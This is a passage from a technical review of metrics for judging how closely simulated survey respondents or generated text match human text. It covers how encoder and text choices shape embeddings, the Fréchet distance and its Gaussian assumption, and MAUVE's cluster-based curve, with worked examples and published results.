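Pimentel and colleagues and Mehri and colleagues also apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the embeddings vary most. They keep enough directions to account for 90% of the variance and drop the rest. This makes the later steps easier, but a direction with little variance can still separate people from a model. Suppose the total variance is 1 and that, along one direction, human answers average −0.05 and model answers +0.05, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. The two averages are five standard deviations apart, so this direction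 alone would be enough to identify the source of nearly every answer. But with equal numbers of human and model answers, it contributes only 0.05² + 0.02² = 0.0029, or 0.3% of the variance, so the analysis may well discard it.

### What the vectors register

Pimentel and colleagues tested what embeddings record by damaging human text in known ways. They split 5,000 human-written web articles into two sets of 2,500, kept one as the reference, and compared it with altered versions of the other, one for each type of alteration. The two sets contain different articles, so comparing them unaltered shows how far apart two ordinary sets of human text are. For each comparison, they grouped the embeddings into clusters and measured how differently the two sets were spread across them, as MAUVE does.

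The examples in this table are invented. The original text is "The government should spend more on the schools. It should pay the teachers better."

| Alteration | Example | Effect on the measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| Remove "a", "an" and "the" | Government should spend more on schools. It should pay teachers better. | Almost none |
| Cut to a third of the length | The government should spend more | Larger than for removing articles |
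| Swap first halves between texts | My sister keeps bees. It should pay the teachers better. | A noticeable increase |
| Remove all stopwords | government spend schools. pay teachers better. | Very large |
| Shuffle the words | teachers the on should better schools it spend the more government pay should the | Very large |

Stopwords are common words, such as "that" and "so", that mainly serve grammar. Removing them and shuffling words both have large effects, which shows that GPT-2's vectors reflect more than a text's topics. The effect of swapping first halves shows that the vectors also reflect, to some extent, whether a text is coherent.

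More worryingly, human text with every article ("a", "an" and "the") removed was closer to the reference set than fluent text from the largest GPT-2 model. Pimentel and colleagues compared the clusters using five formulas, including MAUVE's, and all five put the alterations in the same order. The insensitivity to articles therefore comes from the embeddings or their clustering, not from the formula.

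They suggest that this insensitivity may help when comparing strong models, because such models nearly always write grammatically and differ in other ways. They also warn that a developer could exploit it to get a good score with bad text. The argument for it is weaker with simulated respondents, because people typing a quick survey answer leave out articles, and a model that never does so differs from them in a way these vectors barely capture.

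In a second set of tests, Pimentel and colleagues checked whether a text's cluster predicts its properties. Clusters formed from general web text predicted whether a restaurant or shop review was positive or negative, provided there were many clusters, but they didn't predict a news article's author or a forum post's topic with reasonable accuracy. When the researchers formed the clusters from the news articles or forum posts themselves, both predictions worked. The vectors contained the information, but whether the clusters reflected it depended on which other texts were in the collection. A score for survey answers could likewise miss a difference in opinion if the pooled answers vary much more in some other respect, such as which question they answer.

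Clusters also explained only about 20% of the variation in the share of stopwords or punctuation in a text, even with the largest GPT-2 model and many clusters. This seems to conflict with the large effect of removing stopwords. The explanation is probably that ordinary texts vary only a little in their share of stopwords, so removing them all produces a text unlike anything people normally write.

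### Raw conversations or descriptions of behaviour

The researcher also chooses which text to give the encoder. Mehri and colleagues compared 24 simulated chat users with real ones, using 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. For each real conversation, a language model extracted the user's goal, and the simulated user then pursued that goal in a new conversation.

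In their main method, another language model first describes how the user behaves: how they make requests, respond to the assistant, give background and express themselves, and what each message does in the conversation. The instructions for most of these descriptions forbid words specific to the task, so "coding" becomes "executing a task". The encoder then embeds the description instead of the conversation itself. To test whether this step was necessary, Mehri and colleagues also embedded the raw conversations and the user's messages alone. The table gives the range of JS divergences from real users across the 24 simulators.

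| Text given to the encoder | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 0.04–0.17 | 0.28–0.43 |
| User's messages only | 0.07–0.16 | 0.25–0.36 |
| Description of behaviour | 0.25–0.61 | 0.41–0.66 |

On coding, embedding the raw conversations made most simulators look close to real users, with 19 of the 24 scoring above 0.8 on MAUVE. Embedding descriptions instead gave no score above 0.23. On writing, the raw conversations already showed a clear gap, with no MAUVE score above 0.18, and the descriptions widened it. The writing results contradict Mehri and colleagues' statement that the raw texts gave low divergences for all simulators.

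The design of the experiment helps explain the coding result. Every simulator received its goals from the real conversations, so the simulated and real conversations covered the same subjects. An encoder that mainly captures subject will therefore produce similar embeddings for both, no matter how differently the users behave. Mehri and colleagues likewise attribute the similarity to overlapping words and meanings.

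The inequality given earlier also applies when a language model writes the descriptions, because the same model processed both sets in the same way. Apart from sampling error, the true gap between the raw conversations must therefore be at least as large as the gap between the descriptions. Sampling error seems to be small here, since two matched sets of real users had JS divergences of 0.03 on coding and 0.02 on writing. The low scores for raw coding conversations therefore understate the gap.

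The simulators may not be responsible for all of the difference between real and simulated users, because the real users had talked to ChatGPT and the simulated ones to a Qwen model, and people adapt to the assistant they are using. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

They also had 15 graduate students pick the odd one out from sets of three descriptions, two from the same cluster and one from another. The students were right 87% of the time, which shows that the clusters group descriptions that people find similar. But the students read only the descriptions, so the test can't show whether the descriptions were accurate or left out something important.

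Because descriptions of this kind leave out the subject, a simulator that asked about only one subject could look as varied as real users if its manner varied enough. They would be a poor choice for a survey, where researchers usually want to know the content of the answers.

### Encoders agree, but on what?

Researchers often check an encoder by swapping it for another and seeing whether the models under test keep their order. They usually measure this with the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. Pillutla and colleagues did this for MAUVE with text from GPT-2 models of several sizes and sampling settings. Rankings from GPT-2's own embeddings correlated at 0.96 with those from RoBERTa, a model of a different design, and at 0.99 with those from GloVe.

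They also tested whether an encoder favours text from its own model. They computed MAUVE for news articles written by GPT-2 and by Grover, a model built for news, using embeddings from each model. Grover's articles scored closer to real news with both encoders, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97.

Mehri and colleagues found slightly lower agreement when they ranked their 24 simulators using three modern encoders. The correlations between pairs of encoders ranged from 0.80 to 0.97, depending on the pair and the divergence. All three encoders received the same behaviour descriptions, though, so their agreement doesn't test the descriptions.

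Changing the text had a much larger effect than changing the encoder. From the JS divergences that Mehri and colleagues publish, one can calculate the rank correlation between the ranking based on whole conversations and the one based on descriptions. It is 0.07 for coding and 0.34 for writing. UserLM-8b, a model trained on real users' messages, comes 21st of 24 on writing when the encoder gets whole conversations and first when it gets descriptions. (It was trained on WildChat, which overlaps with the test data, so its first place may be flattering.)

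GloVe shows most clearly why agreement between encoders isn't enough. Its rankings are almost the same as GPT-2's, and they match human judgements of which text seems more human-like slightly better, with a correlation of 0.93 against 0.86, though the comparison covers only eight systems, so the advantage may be chance. But GloVe ignores word order. Shuffling every word in a human text wouldn't change its GloVe score, but it would change its GPT-2 embeddings. The two encoders agree because none of the systems compared shuffles its words. A rank correlation describes only the systems compared, so the encoders could disagree about a new simulator with an unusual fault.

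GloVe also skips words outside its vocabulary, which would include many typos. People make typos often and language models rarely do, so a comparison of survey answers would miss one of the more obvious differences between them.

Rankings do depend somewhat on the encoder. When Pillutla and colleagues replaced learned embeddings with direct measures of shared word sequences, the correlation with the GPT-2 rankings fell to 0.73 for one measure and 0.78 for the other. Agreement with human judgements fell further, to 0.50 and 0.29. Because these measures were slow to compute, the researchers used only 800 and 200 texts instead of the usual 5,000, which may explain part of the fall.

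The field of image generation relied on an encoder with a systematic bias, the Inception network that gives FID its name. Pillutla and colleagues cite a 2023 study of this encoder by Stein and colleagues. With Inception embeddings, diffusion models scored much worse than an older type of image generator, although people judged the diffusion images to be at least as realistic. Researchers who all used Inception would have agreed on the wrong ranking.

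Kang and colleagues suspect a similar bias in text encoders. They warn that semantic embeddings focus on what a message asserts about the world and typically ignore how the person expresses it, including the emotional, cultural and psychological state behind it. They consider the "how" more important for telling people from simulations, and recommend using a language model's internal states instead of semantic embeddings. They offer no experiment to support the warning. It concerns classifiers trained to tell real messages from simulated ones, but it would also apply to MAUVE and the Fréchet distance, which use the same kind of vectors.

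The evidence only partly supports the warning. Kang and colleagues' own MAUVE scores, which use a general text-embedding model, still separate base models from instruction-tuned ones, so the embeddings capture at least some of what instruction tuning changes. Using internal states doesn't fully solve the problem either. The GPT-2 vectors that Pimentel and colleagues tested are internal states, and they reflected whether a review was positive but barely changed when articles were missing.

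Encoders can therefore agree even when they all miss the same difference, because that difference can't affect any of their rankings. A more direct check is to introduce the difference into human text, as Pimentel and colleagues did. For example, a researcher who suspects that an encoder misses spelling errors can correct the spelling in half of the human answers and see whether that half's score against the other half changes by more than chance would explain.

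## The Fréchet distance: comparing means and spreads

After an encoder turns two sets of answers into vectors, each set forms a cloud of points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The Fréchet distance summarises each cloud by its average position and its spread, then measures how far apart the two summaries are. The distance has no upper limit, and lower is better, with 0 meaning that the two summaries match.

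### From images to text

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced the score in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* to evaluate image generators. They reasoned that two distributions are equal if enough different functions have the same average under both. For these functions they chose polynomials and, for practical reasons, kept only the first- and second-degree ones, which give the mean and covariance. Their vectors came from the Inception image network, hence the name Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. To test it, they damaged photographs of celebrities with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, or mixed in unrelated images. The FID rose steadily with the amount of damage, while the older Inception Score, which doesn't use real images, changed erratically.

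The same paper trained a text generator, but evaluated it by the frequencies of short sequences because the FID "only works for images". That limit comes from the Inception network, not the formula. Within a year, *Eval all, trust a few, do wrong to none* (2018) and *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (2018) had replaced Inception with InferSent, an encoder that turns a sentence into 4,096 numbers. They called the result the Fréchet InferSent Distance, also abbreviated FID.

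Later papers gave the text version other names. *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (2019) used BERT and introduced the name Fréchet BERT Distance (FBD). *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) used another encoder and called the measure Fréchet Embedding Distance. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, report an "FBD" computed from GPT-2 Large vectors, while Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, use both "BERT-FID" and "FBD" for the text version. Ramesh, Smolyak and colleagues (2025), in *SynthTextEval*, still call it the Fréchet Inception Distance, although it doesn't use an Inception network.

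The name therefore doesn't identify the encoder used, and scores from different encoders aren't comparable. For example, doubling every number in the embeddings quadruples the distance, even though the texts are the same. The formula varies too. The 2019 paper that introduced the name FBD takes the square root of the whole expression, so a distance of 0.64 on the usual scale becomes 0.8.

### The formula

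Let μ₁ and C₁ be the mean and covariance of the human set's embeddings, and μ₂ and C₂ those of the simulated set's. The Fréchet distance is

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

The first term is the squared distance between the two average positions, and the second compares the spreads. A covariance matrix has the variance of each dimension on its diagonal, and its other entries show how pairs of dimensions vary together. The trace, Tr, is the sum of the diagonal, so Tr C₁ is the total variance of the human set.

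The part with the square root measures how much spread the two sets share. If both covariances equal C, then (C·C)^½ is C and the whole second term is zero. If a model always gives the same answer, C₂ is zero and the second term equals Tr C₁, the full variance of the human answers.

The off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrices also matter. Suppose one dimension reflects trust in the police and another trust in the courts, and each has a variance of 1 in both sets. The correlation between them is 0.9 in people's answers and 0 in the model's. Comparing only the variances would show no difference, but the spread term is 0.61.

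### Why this is a distance between distributions

The formula answers a question about moving one cloud onto the other. Pair every human answer with a simulated one, and average the squared distance between partners. The smallest average that any pairing can achieve is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance. If X and Y are the vectors of a randomly chosen pair, and E stands for the average over pairs, then

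E‖X − Y‖² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr C₁ + Tr C₂ − 2 Tr K

where K is the covariance between partners. The choice of pairing affects only K, so the best pairing makes partners vary together as closely as possible. In one dimension, a covariance can't be larger than the product of the two standard deviations, σ₁σ₂. Putting in that maximum gives

(μ₁ − μ₂)² + σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁σ₂ = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

In more dimensions, the largest possible value of Tr K is Tr (C₁C₂)^½, which gives the full formula.

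Two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions always reach this maximum. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) write out the pairing that reaches it, a linear map that shifts and stretches one Gaussian onto the other. For Gaussians, the Fréchet distance therefore equals the squared Wasserstein-2 distance. Distributions of other shapes may fall short of the maximum, in which case the squared Wasserstein-2 distance is larger than the Fréchet distance. Apart from sampling error, the Fréchet distance can therefore understate the gap between two sets of embeddings but can't overstate it.

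### One score, several faults

Take a single dimension in which human answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Three very different simulators get the same score:

| Simulator | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean term | Spread term | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Shifted | 0.8 | 1 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Too varied | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

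Reporting the two terms separately distinguishes the collapsed simulator from the shifted one. This requires no extra computation, since any program that computes the distance already computes both terms. However, the spread term doesn't show whether the simulated responses vary too little or too much, so distinguishing the first simulator from the third also requires reporting the variances themselves.

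With real scores, too, a generator that has lost variety can have almost the same Fréchet distance as one that produces varied nonsense. Franca and Tong compared programs that generate web text, using 1,024 samples from each. CoBit-M, a trained model whose samples repeat one another's wording, had a distance of 716 from real text. A deliberately crude program that picks common words at random and then repeats the whole sequence had a distance of 708. On a measure of wording shared between samples, CoBit-M scored 0.55, while the crude program scored 0.05, the same as real text. Franca and Tong report only the total distances, so we can't tell how much each term contributed.

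The formula also responds weakly to mild collapse because it squares the difference in standard deviations. If a simulator keeps a fraction r of the human standard deviation in every direction, the spread term is (1 − r)² times the human variance. Losing a tenth of the standard deviation therefore produces only 1% of the value for total collapse. Losing half produces 25%, although it removes three quarters of the variance. The ratio of simulated to human variance is easier to interpret and worth reporting alongside the distance.

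A collapsed model can easily have a small mean term. *Distribution Aware Metrics for Conditional Natural Language Generation* (Chan, Ni and colleagues, 2022) describes a photograph for which five people wrote captions, each with different details, such as a red robe, a man cooking or where the two people were looking. A leading captioning model produced "A woman sitting in a kitchen next to a man" all ten times. This caption contains what most of the human captions share, so its embedding probably lies near their centre. Most of the Fréchet distance would then come from the spread term. The paper proposes the Fréchet BERT Distance for comparing such sets of captions.

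Lee and Kim further divide the distance by direction. In each direction they measure how far the best pairing moves points on average, and the contributions from a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the total. They used this to compare Stable Diffusion images with real photographs. Of 2,048 directions, one, which ran from cluttered scenes to simple ones, accounted for 24% of the distance. The mean of the generated images was shifted towards the simple end. Along the next most important direction, which mixed brightness, weather and indoor or outdoor settings, the means matched, but the generated images had lost variety, with only 56% of the variance of the real ones.

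This breakdown also explained why giving the generator more computing steps worsened the FID, even though it improved an automatic quality rating of the individual images. Two thirds of the increase in FID came from a further shift towards simple scenes. Lee and Kim applied the method to images, videos and proteins, but it needs only means and covariances, so a researcher could also use it to find out which aspects of survey answers a model fails to vary. The directions would be hard to interpret, though. Even for images, Lee and Kim's list of 24 photographic concepts described the first direction fairly well, the second loosely and the third hardly at all.

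### The Gaussian assumption

Heusel and colleagues assumed that the embeddings were Gaussian because the Gaussian has the highest entropy, or unpredictability, of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, so it adds the least structure beyond those two quantities. This makes it a sensible default, but real embeddings may not have this shape, and opinions often don't.

Suppose people are evenly split between two positions, −1 and +1. Their mean is 0 and their variance is 1. A simulator whose answers follow a bell curve with the same mean and variance gets a Fréchet distance of 0. Yet about 38% of its answers lie between −0.5 and +0.5, where there are no people. The squared Wasserstein-2 distance is 0.40, which comes from matching the lower half of the simulated answers with −1 and the upper half with +1. A researcher relying on the Fréchet distance would conclude that the simulation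 was perfect, although it had replaced a polarised public with a mostly moderate one.

The score is also 0 in the reverse case, when the human answers follow the bell curve and the simulator answers only −1 or +1, despite severe response collapse.

Extreme collapse of this kind is easier to detect when the embeddings have many dimensions. A model that gives only k different answers produces embeddings that vary in at most k − 1 directions, and the human variance in all the remaining directions counts in full towards the distance. Such a model can score near 0 only if human answers also vary in very few directions. Extra dimensions don't help detect the loss of polarisation, because the moderate simulator can match the human covariance in every direction.

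The practical effect of the Gaussian assumption is less clear. Franca and Tong found that, with the encoder held fixed, the Fréchet distance ranked text generators almost exactly as MAUVE and two other scores did, none of which fits Gaussians. Changing the encoder moved one model from second place to ninth. The encoder therefore mattered far more than the Gaussian assumption for these generators, but the comparison didn't include a simulator of a divided population, for which the assumption would matter most. Pillutla and colleagues tried computing MAUVE with Gaussian fits and found that the fits worked only after an extreme reduction in the number of dimensions.

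SOL, a measure by Kornhardt and colleagues, avoids the assumption. It uses the fact that in one dimension, the best pairing of two sets matches the lowest value with the lowest, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. SOL projects the vectors of all of a text's tokens onto many random directions, then sorts and compares the values in each direction. Kornhardt and colleagues tested it on an even mixture of world news and sports articles. The distance from the original mixture rose as they removed sports articles, and also when they added articles on two new topics. Like the Fréchet distance, SOL gives a single number that doesn't show whether there is too little variety or too much.

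### Fréchet BERT Distance and human ratings

In *Assessing Dialogue Systems with Distribution Distances*, Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested whether the Fréchet distance agrees with human judgement of chatbots. They used six collections of rated responses, with 60 to 150 samples each. They joined each response to the user's message, turned the pair into a single vector with BERT or its successor RoBERTa, and computed the distance between the real and generated pairs. (Their printed formula omits the square on the mean term.) They then compared how the distance ranked the systems with how human ratings ranked them.

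The researchers also used a Shapiro–Wilk test to check whether each dimension of the embeddings was Gaussian. In the table, a value of 1 means a perfect fit to a Gaussian, and each letter marks a separate collection of ratings.

| Collection | Rank correlation, BERT | Rank correlation, RoBERTa | Gaussian fit, BERT | Gaussian fit, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaChat (M) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
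| DailyDialog (H) | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| ConvAI2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| DailyDialog (Z) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| PersonaChat (Z) | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

With RoBERTa, the correlations are high throughout. Xiang and colleagues suggest that this is because RoBERTa's embeddings are closer to Gaussian, but their figures don't support this. The Gaussian fit improved most on PersonaChat (M) and ConvAI2, where the rank correlation didn't change. On EmpatheticDialogues the fit barely improved, yet the correlation doubled. Two other scores in the study that don't assume Gaussians also did better on average with RoBERTa, so it may simply be a better encoder for this task. The tests of fit also examined one dimension at a time, and a set of embeddings can look Gaussian in every dimension without being Gaussian as a whole.

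The correlations are computed from only a few systems. PersonaChat (M) has four, and a random ordering of four systems has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the human ordering perfectly. The samples are also small for estimating a covariance matrix with hundreds of dimensions.

The bigger limitation for response collapse is that people rated the quality of responses, not the variety of a system's output. In the one collection with separate ratings for each quality, the RoBERTa version had a correlation of 0.98 with relevance but only 0.43 with grammar. The systems ranged from early neural chatbots to GPT-2, and often gave irrelevant replies. The study by Xiang and colleagues is therefore good evidence that the distance could detect poor replies from the chatbots of the time. Current models rarely fail in that way, but they still lose variety, and the study didn't test whether the distance detects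 that loss.

### Current use

Franca and Tong's comparison tests total collapse directly by including a program that always outputs the same list of 400 common words. Its generative perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to another language model, was 19.6, close to the 17.1 of real text. Its Fréchet distance was 2,228, compared with 369 to 716 for trained models. The failure was therefore visible in the distance but not in the perplexity. But the output was gibberish, so its average position was probably far from that of real text, and the mean term may have contributed much of the score. A simulator that repeats one sensible answer would be a harder test.

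The results in *SynthTextEval* are less encouraging. The toolkit evaluates artificial documents meant to replace confidential ones, such as medical notes. Ramesh and colleagues tried it on European court cases, comparing three sets of documents with the real cases used for training. Real cases held back for testing scored 0.788. Artificial cases scored 0.790 if the generator was trained with privacy protection and 0.797 if it wasn't. The researchers conclude that by this measure the artificial documents were on par with real ones.

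However, the artificial cases were on average less than half as long as the real ones and used about half as many different words. On the same sets, MAUVE ranged from 0.94 for the real cases down to 0.49. The Fréchet distance between two sets of real cases was 0.788, possibly because of the number of samples, and the differences in the artificial cases added at most 0.009. A Fréchet distance close to the human baseline is therefore weak evidence of a good simulation unless the researcher has checked that known differences would raise it.

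*Training language GANs from Scratch* found that its version of the distance could be sensitive to sentence length, so it ensured that all the models it compared matched the real distribution of lengths. That is reasonable when differences in length don't matter. But when simulating survey respondents, a model that writes a paragraph where most people write three words has a real fault, and matching the lengths first would stop the score from reflecting that fault.

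## MAUVE: comparing how two sets spread over clusters

MAUVE sorts all the texts into clusters by their embeddings, counts what share of each set falls into each cluster, and compares the two lists of shares. It makes no assumption about the shape of either set's distribution of embeddings. A score of 1 means the shares are identical, and a score near 0 means the sets have almost no clusters in common.

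### From texts to shares

The computation starts with one vector for each text. Pillutla and colleagues took theirs from GPT-2 Large, but the method works with any encoder. *ELF* (2026), which introduces a text generator, uses the newer ModernBERT-large. Kang and colleagues embed only the simulated and real chat replies, not the preceding conversations. They pick one of the model's replies to each conversation at random, compute the score, and average it over repeated draws.

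After the principal component analysis and scaling described earlier, the program groups the vectors with k-means. The algorithm places k centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters barely change. The outcome depends on where the centres start, so Pillutla and colleagues run it five times and keep the best result. Their default is 500 clusters for two sets of 5,000 texts.

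MAUVE clusters the human and simulated answers together, so simulated answers unlike anything people write can form their own clusters. If the clusters came from the human answers alone, these answers would be assigned to the nearest human cluster, and a precision failure could go unnoticed.

After this step only the counts matter. Pimentel and colleagues show exactly what the counting leaves out. Let P and Q be the human and model distributions over texts, pⱼ and qⱼ their shares in cluster j, and Pⱼ and Qⱼ the distributions of texts inside that cluster. Then

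KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ pⱼ · log(pⱼ/qⱼ) + Σ pⱼ · KL(Pⱼ ‖ Qⱼ), both summed over j

MAUVE uses only the shares, so it ignores everything in the last sum. A model that wrote one fixed sentence for each kind of answer, in the same proportions as people, would score 1 if the clusters matched those kinds. MAUVE also ignores the distances between clusters, so moving a tenth of a model's answers into a neighbouring cluster lowers the score as much as moving them into a remote cluster of the same size. The Fréchet distance would respond to both the lost variation within clusters and how far the answers moved.

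### Why MAUVE needs a mixture

Below, P is the list of shares for people and Q is the list for the model. The KL divergence between them depends on the direction in which it is computed. KL(P ‖ Q) measures coverage failure, because it is large when people often give a kind of answer that the model rarely gives. KL(Q ‖ P) is large in the opposite case, when the model often gives a kind of answer that is rare among people, so it measures precision failure.

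Either KL divergence can easily be infinite. Suppose people divide evenly among four clusters, while the model splits its answers evenly between two of them. KL(Q ‖ P) is ln 2, or 0.69, but KL(P ‖ Q) contains the term 0.25 · ln(0.25/0), which is infinite. KL(P ‖ Q) would also be infinite if the model missed only one very rare kind of answer, so an infinite value doesn't show whether the gap is slight or severe. Empty clusters are common in practice. Pillutla and colleagues found that about 2% of the shares were zero even for the GPT-2 text that scored best, and about 29% for the GPT-2 text that scored worst.

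MAUVE therefore compares each set with a mixture of the two:

R = λP + (1 − λ)Q

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. The mixture has no empty cluster where either set has answers. Each of its shares is at least λ times the human one, so KL(P ‖ R) can't exceed ln(1/λ). For the model that misses two clusters, KL(P ‖ R) at λ = ½ is 0.14.

There is also a reason to use this mixture rather than some other distribution S as the point of comparison. For any S,

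λ · KL(P ‖ S) + (1 − λ) · KL(Q ‖ S) = λ · KL(P ‖ R) + (1 − λ) · KL(Q ‖ R) + KL(R ‖ S)

Only the last term depends on S, and it is zero when S equals R. So no other distribution can be closer than R to both sets at once, and the mixtures for different values of λ are the best available compromises between the two sets.

### Four clusters worked through

Suppose again that people divide evenly among four clusters, with a share of 0.25 in each. This time the model puts 0.85 of its answers in one cluster and 0.05 in each of the others. At λ = ½ the shares of the mixture are 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, and the divergences are

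KL(P ‖ R) = 0.25 · ln(0.25/0.55) + 3 · 0.25 · ln(0.25/0.15) = 0.186

KL(Q ‖ R) = 0.85 · ln(0.85/0.55) + 3 · 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.15) = 0.205

MAUVE converts each divergence into a number between 0 and 1 by taking e^(−c·KL), where Pillutla and colleagues set the constant c to 5. KL(Q ‖ R) gives the horizontal (precision) coordinate of a point, and KL(P ‖ R) gives the vertical (coverage) coordinate. At λ = ½ the point is (0.36, 0.39).

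Nothing makes ½ the right value of λ, so the program repeats the calculation for many values.

| λ | Mixture | KL(P ‖ R) | KL(Q ‖ R) | Precision coordinate | Coverage coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.79, 0.07, 0.07, 0.07 | 0.667 | 0.012 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.67, 0.11, 0.11, 0.11 | 0.369 | 0.084 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.186 | 0.205 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| 0.7 | 0.43, 0.19, 0.19, 0.19 | 0.070 | 0.379 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
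| 0.9 | 0.31, 0.23, 0.23, 0.23 | 0.009 | 0.628 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

The points form a curve that falls from the top left of a unit square to the bottom right. MAUVE is the area under this curve, which is about 0.35 here. If the two sets had identical shares, every point would be (1, 1) and the area would be 1. If they had no cluster in common, the coordinates would be (1 − λ)⁵ and λ⁵, and the area would be 1/252, or about 0.004, which is the lowest possible score with c = 5.

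A larger c lowers all scores. Pillutla and colleagues chose 5 because it gives readable values for both good and bad text. They state that c never changes which of two models scores higher. This is true if one model's curve lies above the other's throughout, but a different c can reverse the order if the curves cross.

### What the area hides

A researcher looking for response collapse needs the coverage coordinate, especially at small λ. As λ approaches 0, the mixture approaches the model's own distribution, and the coverage coordinate approaches e^(−c·KL(P ‖ Q)). As λ approaches 1, the precision coordinate approaches e^(−c·KL(Q ‖ P)).

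The area combines the two. If we swap the sets in the example, so that people concentrate on one kind of answer and the model spreads evenly over four, the coordinates switch and the area is still 0.35. MAUVE can therefore give the same score to a collapsed simulator and to one that is far too varied, as the spread term of the Fréchet distance can.

This also happens with real text. Pillutla and colleagues generated text from the smallest version of Grover, a news generator, using ancestral sampling and nucleus sampling. Ancestral sampling draws from all possible tokens. Nucleus sampling draws only from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.96, which excludes the least likely ones. The MAUVE scores were 0.700 and 0.701, but the curves showed that nucleus sampling had slightly less precision failure and more coverage failure.

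The midpoint of the curve can be misleading on its own. At λ = ½, the earlier model that misses two of four clusters but never gives an answer outside the human range has a precision coordinate of 0.24 and a coverage coordinate of 0.49, so precision looks like the bigger problem. This happens because shares must add up to 1, so a model that omits some kinds of answer has to give others too often, and at the midpoint this excess counts for more than the omission. The original divergences, infinite for coverage and 0.69 for precision, correctly show that coverage is the bigger problem. The MAUVE software returns the full curve and both lists of shares, so a researcher can examine them without further computation.

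### Tests on GPT-2 text

The main validation of MAUVE dates from 2021 and used models that are now very old. Pillutla and colleagues gave GPT-2 the first 35 tokens of each of 5,000 web articles and had it continue the text for up to 1,024 tokens, or about 750 words. Earlier research had shown that greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, produces the worst text, and that nucleus sampling usually beats ancestral sampling. The MAUVE scores for the largest GPT-2 followed the same order, at 0.02 for greedy decoding, 0.88 for ancestral sampling and 0.94 for nucleus sampling.

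They also built a deliberately bad generator to fool measures based on predictability. It picks the first 15% of a text's tokens at random, then chooses the rest so that the text's perplexity matches that of human writing. The two perplexities were close, at 12.55 against 12.60, but the text was unintelligible and its MAUVE score was only 0.06.

The low score for greedy decoding doesn't establish that MAUVE detects response collapse. About 86% of the greedy texts had ended up repeating a phrase, a fault visible in a single text. Each text also continued a different article, so the test didn't involve repeated answers to one prompt. Beam search, a related method that keeps several promising continuations and finally selects a highly probable one, scored 0.04 with the smallest GPT-2. When Pillutla and colleagues prevented it from repeating any sequence of four tokens, the score rose to 0.44,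 so much of the penalty was for repetition within a text.

A study with 214 crowd workers compared MAUVE with human judgement. Each worker saw two continuations of the same opening, at most 256 tokens long, and chose the more human-like, interesting or sensible one. The continuations came from nine sources: eight combinations of model size and sampling method, plus real text. This makes 36 pairs of sources, and each pair received 90 ratings. The ratings were used to give each source a strength w, such that the log odds of people preferring source i to source j equal wᵢ − wⱼ. The study then compared the ranking by strength with the ranking by MAUVE.

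In 2023 they recalculated the correlations more cautiously. Because scores vary between runs, they moved each score up or down by one standard deviation, choosing the combination that gave the lowest correlation with the raters. The table also shows generation perplexity, which ranks models by how close their text's perplexity is to that of human text.

| Raters' question | MAUVE, 2021 | MAUVE, worst case, 2023 | Generation perplexity, worst case, 2023 |
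|---|---|---|---|
| More human-like | 0.952 | 0.857 | 0.810 |
| More interesting | 0.810 | 0.714 | 0.643 |
| More sensible | 0.857 | 0.762 | 0.738 |

With only eight combinations to rank, a correlation of 0.952 means that two pairs of neighbours are in the wrong order. In both pairs, MAUVE scored a smaller model with nucleus sampling higher, while the raters found a larger model with ancestral sampling more human-like. In the worst case, MAUVE's lead over perplexity is small. But a bad generator can easily score well on perplexity, as the deliberately bad one showed.

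People judged individual texts, as in the chatbot tests of the Fréchet distance, so they couldn't notice when a model's answers were too alike. Pillutla and colleagues cite a study that bears more directly on lost variety, Su and Xu's 2022 study of contrastive search, a method that chooses each token by a fixed rule from fewer than ten candidates. Raters preferred its text to that of nucleus sampling, but its MAUVE score was lower. Pillutla and colleagues attribute the low score to coverage failure, because the method can't produce the occasional surprising words that people use. This explanation is plausible, and we would expect this pattern from a score that penalises good but uniform text.

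The clearest test used images. StyleGAN2-ADA, which generates human faces, has a setting, ψ, that controls how far each face can depart from an average one. At ψ = 0.3 the faces are high quality but look very similar. At ψ = 1 they vary in hair, glasses, expression and head angle, and at 1.2 some become distorted. Pillutla and colleagues compared 50,000 generated faces at each setting with 50,000 photographs. MAUVE scored ψ = 1 best, followed by 1.2, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Its score therefore worsened steadily as ψ fell below 1, which removes variety but keeps the individual images good, much as response collapse does. The Fréchet distance gave the same order, so this experiment supports both measures.

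Survey answers are also shorter than the texts in these experiments, often only a sentence long. Pillutla and colleagues recommend texts of at least 256 tokens, and preferably 512, because MAUVE may not always capture differences between shorter ones.

### MAUVE against the Fréchet distance

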